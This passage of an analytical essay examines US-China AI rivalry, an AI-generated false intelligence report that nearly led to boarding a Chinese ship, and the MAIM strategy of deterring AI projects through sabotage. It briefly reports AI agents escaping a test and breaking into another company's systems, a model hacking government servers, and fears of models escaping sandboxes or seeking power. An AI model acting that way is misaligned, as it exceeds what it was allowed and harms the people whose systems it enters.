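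Berkowitz, citing the White House's fact sheet, reports that the two governments agreed at the summit to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The fact sheet calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump had just adopted "Super Intelligence" as his name for all AI, so the title doesn't indicate that the two governments were discussing AI far beyond human ability.

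Chinese security officials seem to have had two different worries about AI. Gunitsky reports that the minister of state security wrote in September that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, and that the country's internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. The first worry gives China a reason to build its own AI, while the second is a reason for caution no matter who builds it.

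The American military was hurrying to adopt AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had presented a strategy for an "AI-first" force that would use AI in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

In September, both presidents accepted a telephone line that might make accidents less dangerous, but no limit on building. Leaders who tolerate danger without wanting it would behave like this, but so would leaders who think the danger is slight, because a telephone line requires them to give up very little.

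### The Chinese ship

Biddle, writing in The Intercept, thought the argument about extinction had distracted people from a nearer danger. His headline concerned an episode that happened in the spring, during the American war with Iran. CNN broke the story on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the format apparently made the flawed analysis look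 like any other intelligence product.

The report circulated within the military, which prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials re-examined the intelligence and found the mistake. They halted the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

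CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode. It could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The later articles add opinions but no independent evidence.

From what is known, American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship by mistake. The Maritime Executive thought a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. One of CNN's sources said that the episode "almost started a war", but that goes further than the evidence supports. A war would also have required China to respond with force and the United States to answer in kind. For the episode to have led to human extinction, as Biddle suggested it could have, somebody would have had to choose each of several further steps.

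Even so, this is the kind of mechanism Schelling had in mind. Nobody in Washington had decided to provoke China, yet an error passed from an analyst to commanders and set armed forces in motion. People made every decision along the way, as Pauly and McDermott would expect, but they based those decisions on false information. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before.

### Whether either government became more afraid

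None of the reports suggests that Chinese leaders knew in the spring that American forces were about to board the ship. If they did not know, the near miss cannot have influenced them then.

Xi and his generals could read about the false AI-generated US intelligence in September, but the public reaction in China came from analysts. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University, who wanted mechanisms to keep technical failures from becoming security crises. He said the two countries could set these up without sharing algorithms or military models. His comments appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper, so the government probably did not object to them, but they do not show what Xi or his generals believe.

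The new incident channel may not be better evidence, even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on it with Chinese officials the weekend after CNN's report and the two governments announced it a week later. They had agreed in May to talk about AI and were planning the meeting by July, before the public knew about the ship. Some American officials already knew and may have wanted a channel partly for that reason, though none has said so.

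Other incidents could also have made a channel seem useful. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. During Xi's visit, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert wrote in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that this raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems causing hostile acts without a political decision. A government that mistook such an act for a deliberate attack might retaliate against a rival that had not ordered it.

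The channel suggests that both governments consider accidents likely enough to prepare for, but it does not show that fear of an accident would make either of them give up something it wanted. The American military's habits are a further reason for doubt. According to CNN, months after the near miss involving the ship, the armed forces and intelligence agencies still had no single standard for checking AI-produced information.

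A working channel would also somewhat weaken a threat that leaves something to chance, because the coercer would have less danger to threaten. An American official could have used the channel to explain a mistaken boarding before Chinese leaders decided how to respond, which would have made both countries safer.

### Which causes the record supports

The company heads' record is consistent with wanting to win and believing that others would build AI anyway. Amodei has warned of the danger, so he believes in it unless his warnings are insincere. Coxon accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", a phrase Tom's Hardware used in its headline, but a leader who has no taste for risk could still take that gamble if he thought staying out would be worse.

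Trump's wish to beat China could come from the size of the prize or from fear of losing, and his reluctance to regulate AI could also come from disbelief that anyone will lose control of it. Xi's case needs less explanation, because Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing for superintelligence at all. Nothing either president reportedly said or did at the summit shows that he thinks a catastrophe is likely and accepts it. The belief that a coercer would face such a leader comes largely from the odds of catastrophe stated by people in the AI industry, who do not command armies.

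Two observations would help separate the causes: how a leader behaves after strong evidence that his own country's project is dangerous, and how he behaves after proof that his rival has stopped.

| Why he keeps building | After strong evidence of danger | After proof that the rival has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief in the danger | Slows down | Carries on |
| Dread of losing | Carries on while the rival builds | Stops if he believes in the danger |
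| Large prize | Carries on up to his limit | Carries on up to his limit |
| Indifference or a taste for gambling | Carries on | Carries on |

The break-ins of 2026 were a weak version of the first test. Both presidents continued to reject a slowdown afterwards, but a hacked server is much less serious than a catastrophe, and a leader could reasonably have decided that engineers would fix the problem. Nobody has been able to run the second test, because neither country has stopped and neither could prove it had.

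Private evidence would reveal more than speeches, as Castro's letter revealed more than Mao's remarks in Moscow. Suppose a president's own experts told him that his country's project had a one-in-four chance of ending in loss of control, and inspectors confirmed that the rival had stopped. If he believed both and still ordered the project to continue, fear of losing could not explain his choice. If he then agreed to stop in return for a guaranteed share of the gains from a slower, safer project, he had probably wanted the prize. If he refused that offer, a coercer would have good reason to think that he was indifferent to disaster or liked the gamble.

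## Threats to sabotage AI projects

A coercer that can stop a rival's AI project does not have to work out why the rival keeps building. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (a founder of the data company Scale AI), proposed a strategy based on this possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each leading state would be ready to sabotage the others' projects, so none would dare to bid for AI dominance. A leader who accepts catastrophe might bid anyway, and MAIM would then depend on how well the sabotage worked.

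### What would set off an attack

A government has reason to fear that a rival with superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected a government facing either danger to disable the rival's project rather than wait.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja give the clearest trigger for sabotage, an "intelligence recursion" in which large numbers of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human help. They say that on most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to disrupt it. But it may be hard to tell when a recursion has started. Rendall and colleagues think an early form has arguably begun, because AI coding agents already do so much of the engineering.

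The attacks would escalate in stages, starting with covert sabotage, such as spoiling the training of a new model. A state could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest attacks gives the target a chance to back down.

Inspections are meant to keep states from attacking the wrong projects, since inspectors could tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that only runs chatbots. States would use the threat of sabotage to demand these inspections. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is circular, because a state can't threaten to punish violations that it needs inspections to detect. It would have to threaten something else first, which the target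 would probably resist as blackmail.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, however, a state would attack before its rival had used AI against anyone. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Mazarr objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the nuclear comparison was only a teaching aid. They argue that sabotage can deter even if the target never learns who did it.

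### When defiance costs nothing extra

MAIM contains two threats. One is denial, meaning that sabotage may destroy the project. The other is a shared risk that an attack on a nuclear power's data centres will start a war neither side can contain.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, found a weakness in the threat of denial. In the passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that halting a project is about as bad for a government as suffering an attack on it. The government loses the project either way, so it has little reason to stop beforehand.

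Suppose a leader values winning the race for AI dominance at 100 and losing his project at 0, whether he gives it up or someone destroys it. If sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of success, a leader who defies the threat still has a 10 per cent chance of winning, so defiance is worth 10 on average. If sabotage has a 99 per cent chance of success, defiance is worth 1. Compliance is worth 0, so defiance is never worse than compliance as long as trying to win does him no other harm.

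Trying does cost something, of course. If the money, chips and electricity would be worth *c* in other uses and the prize is worth *V*, denial alone deters once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds

1 − c/V

If an AI project costs 5 and its success is worth 100 to the leader pursuing it, sabotage must succeed more than 95 per cent of the time to deter him. If success is worth 1,000, the threshold rises to 99.5 per cent. A leader who thinks superintelligence would let him dominate the world is therefore almost impossible to deter by denial alone.

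A leader who thought an AI project worth finishing, despite the danger of losing control of the AI, would still attempt it under a threat of sabotage. A 90 per cent chance of sabotage would reduce the chances of victory and catastrophe by the same proportion, leaving a tenth of the project's expected value.

The risk of war must therefore do most of the deterring. Let *R* be the leader's resolve in Powell's formula, and let σ be the chance that sabotage succeeds if war does not come first. If successful sabotage leaves him no worse off than giving way, the highest risk of war he will accept is

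(1 − σ)R / (1 − σR)

| Leader's resolve | Sabotage never works | Works half the time | Works 90% of the time | Works 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 47% | 8% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sabotage makes a small risk of war a much stronger deterrent, even when sabotage alone would deter no one. A leader whose resolve is 40 per cent would back down at a 6 per cent risk of war if he expected sabotage to work nine times in ten, because he would be risking disaster for a much smaller chance of winning.

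But a leader whose resolve is 90 per cent would still accept a 47 per cent risk of war. If the coercer will accept no more than a 10 per cent risk of war, its sabotage would have to work about 99 times in 100 to deter this leader. A leader who prefers war to giving way would continue whatever the risk of war or the success rate of sabotage.

### A rival who races at all costs

In reply to the RAND objection, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that pursued superintelligence regardless of the consequences. They say sabotage would slow the rival down, protecting against sabotage would use up its resources, and its defiance would reveal its intentions.

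Effective sabotage would slow an adversary's AI project even if threats did not frighten him. Hendrycks and Khoja are optimistic that such sabotage is feasible. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

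Abecassis is less confident that sabotage would work. In MIRI's analysis, developers who noticed that someone had spoiled a training run could go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the AI war games he had come across, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed development but never stopped it. He admits that this sample of games is limited.

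A delay could be enough if the coercer only wants to prevent a monopoly. If a project needs 12 more months and sabotage cuts its speed by a quarter, it takes 16 months, and a competitor three months behind would finish first. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* counts stealing a rival's model as a kind of maiming, since it narrows the gap. Theft would work even against a leader who feared nothing, but it would not reduce the risk of losing control of the AI, because the copy would be as hard to control as the original.

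A determined leader can also try again. If sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, there is a 52 per cent chance that at least one of seven attempts gets through.

A leader who expects sabotage will divert resources from research to protect the project, even if he isn't afraid of war. He may think the protection is worth it, though. If it reduces the chance of successful sabotage from 90 to 50 per cent, his chance of finishing rises from 10 to 50 per cent, which could easily justify a year's delay. The coercer would then have made him spend money but lost much of its power to stop him.

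Defiance reveals the leader's intentions to other governments but does not itself restrain him, so its value depends on what they do next. Hendrycks and Khoja say only that these governments could justifiably consider "sober next steps". Governments may also be misled if they treat a rival who hardens his project and refuses to negotiate as belligerent, because a government that feared an attack would harden its projects too. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and protect its AI infrastructure so that nobody would gain by striking it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient to help deter conflict.

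Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is to direct the threat of sabotage at the most dangerous methods. Suppose an intelligence recursion would surely win if it survived, but has a 90 per cent chance of being stopped. A slower method has a 20 per cent chance of being stopped and, if it survives, a 40 per cent chance of finishing first. The leader then has a 10 per cent chance of winning with the recursion and a 32 per cent chance with the slower method. Even a leader who does not fear war should choose the slower method. The RAND objection does not apply, because the leader can obey without giving up the whole project. But the coercer must accept a project that could still win, and must be able to tell which method the leader is using.

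Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would race whatever the consequences if it expected such a strong response. They may be right about most governments, but this is a prediction about leaders' priorities, and it doesn't help a state trying to coerce a leader whose priorities are different.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, gives rough probabilities for the case in which the United States leads in AI and China sabotages its projects. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give the whole sequence a probability of about 25 per cent. The same figures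 imply a 17 per cent chance that the attacks cause the delay but the United States refuses to back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and a risk-acceptant American president would be less likely to back down, which would lower the first probability and raise the second.

### The saboteur can be frightened too

A builder can use the risk of war to protect its project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. When both sides face the risk of war, the one more willing to accept it has the advantage, so a builder that accepts more risk might deter the saboteur rather than be deterred.

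Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on AI projects in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. A builder can make attacks likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals something better than attacking. Threats of retaliation are weakest against covert sabotage, because the builder may not know whom to punish.

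Secrecy makes sabotage safer for the coercer, but it also removes much of the danger meant to frighten the builder. Spoiling a training run in a way that looks like a software fault carries little risk of war, whereas a missile strike carries a great deal and can't be hidden. Low-level sabotage therefore works mostly by denial, setting the project back directly, and a coercer that also wants to frighten the builder has to escalate.

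A coercer may have to escalate because milder forms of sabotage no longer work. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better security, helped by AI itself, could make projects resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Deterrence would then rest on threats to fire missiles at a nuclear-armed rival's data centres. The coercer would have only this most dangerous option left against the leader who protects his project most heavily.

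### Attacking on poor evidence

A coercer also has to know when to attack. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments will often misjudge this. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than comparable American ones. Spies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for them to report it.

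A government could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. For example, Arnold imagines American officials noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and mistakenly concluding that it is rushing to build superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones if bids for dominance are rare. Suppose one large project in fifty is a real bid, and an intelligence service recognises 90 per cent of real bids but mistakes 5 per cent of ordinary projects for bids. Only about 27 per cent of its alarms would be correct. False alarms cause needless attacks and also weaken deterrence, because a leader who may suffer sabotage even after stopping has less reason to stop.

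Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack on weak evidence and so attacks first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. This is fair, but a standing policy of sabotage gives officials a reason to act on a doubtful report they might otherwise have ignored.

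*Against racing to AGI* describes how a mistake about a rival's AI project could lead to nuclear conflict. A government wrongly concludes that its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun hiding its work, and considers firing missiles at the data centre to keep its threat of sabotage believable. The danger would grow as algorithms and chips improve, because smaller data centres could do the same work and states would have to watch and threaten more places. Mutual threats could also encourage each side to build AI for fighting and policing the other, which might make the systems more inclined to seek power.

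Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still do not reject deterrence. It might buy time for safety research, and they can't determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater nuclear risk. The comparison looks worse for deterrence when the leader being threatened is risk-acceptant, because he is less likely to slow down and the coercer would still risk war.

### When ambiguity deters

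Critics of MAIM object that AI development has no clear red line comparable to the launch of a nuclear missile. A builder could advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this salami slicing.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on U.S. infrastructure, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

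In both examples, the adversary has far less to gain than AI dominance, so a slight chance of a severe response is enough to deter it from blacking out a power grid or flying over Estonia. A leader determined to achieve AI dominance has much more to gain from finding out which actions would trigger such a response.

What the leader is unsure about also matters. Suppose ten steps lead to superintelligence. One leader is certain that the coercer will attack at one of them and thinks each is equally likely. Another thinks there is a 50% chance that the coercer is bluffing and will never attack. The table shows each leader's estimate of the risk that his next step will trigger an attack, after a given number of steps without one.

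| Steps already taken | Sure that there is a line | Suspects a bluff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 11% | 5% |
| 5 | 20% | 7% |
| 8 | 50% | 8% |
| 9 | 100% | 9% |

A leader who is sure that there is a line will conclude that it is closer after each step that draws no response. If he accepts a risk of at most 10 per cent at each step, he takes one step and stops. He would have taken five if the line had clearly been at step six, so the ambiguity restrains him more than that clear line would have.

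The leader who suspects a bluff suspects it more strongly after each step that doesn't trigger an attack. If he judges each step separately and has the same 10 per cent limit, he takes all ten, even though he faced an even chance of an attack at some point when he began. The leader who is sure that there is a line would also go much further with a higher limit, taking nine steps if it were 50 per cent.

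A cautious leader may hold back if he doesn't know how far his AI project can go before a rival acts against it. But if he doubts that the rival will act at all, he has reason to keep testing the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early, minor sabotage can partly remedy this by showing that the rival has noticed the project and objects to it. This would convince some leaders who suspect a bluff that the threat is real. But if the rival keeps responding with only minor sabotage, the leader may conclude that nothing worse will follow.

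### Four ways to change the choice

A coercer could also try to change what the leader expects to gain or lose. For example, two hypothetical leaders would each lose 90 in a war. The ambitious leader would gain 90 by winning the AI race and lose 10 by giving way. The fearful leader would gain only 10 by winning but lose 80 by giving way, because he expects his rival would then dominate his country. The table gives the highest risk of war that each would accept to keep his project.

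| What changes | Ambitious leader | Fearful leader |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 90% |
| Sabotage would succeed 90% of the time | 11% | 47% |
| Continuing brings a certain penalty of 20 | 44% | 70% |
| He learns that his project has a 20% chance of loss of control | 44% | 88% |
| Assurances remove three-quarters of his loss from giving way | 51% | 30% |

The ambitious leader responds most to denial, while the fearful leader responds most to assurance, which hardly affects the ambitious one. If a coercer combined denial with assurance, the fearful leader would accept only a 4 per cent risk of war. The rows do not show which policy is best, because some changes are harder to bring about than others.

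Denial can target an AI project well before it is finished. Abecassis would draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Other states could see these more easily and would have more time to act, but some of AI's benefits would be delayed. States can also make victory less valuable by protecting what the winner would attack. James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that even very advanced AI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, which could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off outside networks. The attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions. A leader who believed this would expect less from AI dominance and have less to fear if a rival achieved it.

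**Limited punishment** is the second approach to nuclear coercion that Powell studied, alongside threats that leave something to chance. The coercer deliberately does limited harm, such as cutting off trade or disabling a few power stations, and threatens more if the target persists. It decides on each blow, so the threat does not depend on an accident. This makes the approach suitable against a leader who enjoys a gamble, but the harm has to be large compared with the prize. In the table, a penalty of 20 leaves both leaders willing to run a high risk of war. The target can also hit back, and the coercer controls the harm only as long as both sides keep to limited blows.

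**Correcting disbelief** involves two separate beliefs: that superintelligence would be powerful and that its builders might not control it. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This makes them careless about losing control, but also less likely to start a war to prevent a rival from building it. Convincing a leader only that superintelligence would be powerful could therefore make him race harder. Evidence that he might not control it gives him less reason to race because, as *Against racing to AGI* points out, nobody can dominate the world with a system that has escaped his control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine when pausing serves a state's own interest, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In the table, though, evidence of danger has little effect on the fearful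 leader.

**Assurance** is easy to offer but hard to make believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States, if it led in AI, could persuade rivals that it would not use its lead to threaten their survival. A coercer that asks a rival to stop while its own AI advances has to make the same promise, and the promise must still hold once the coercer has become much more powerful. A government that valued domination at 100 and the reputation it would lose by breaking its promise at only 20 would break the promise, but until then it would behave just like an honest government. Even a sincere government may be replaced, or may change its mind when domination becomes possible.

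Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy its rivals' independence even if it later wanted to. Some of their ideas depend on technology that does not exist. They think partial reassurance might be enough, because rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or expect it to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, and say Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

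A state that threatens sabotage could offer a stronger assurance by limiting its own AI project, since it would then have no superintelligence to misuse. Delaney expects that a state worried enough to sabotage its rival would probably accept such limits in return for a slowdown, and that the rival would then be more willing to settle.
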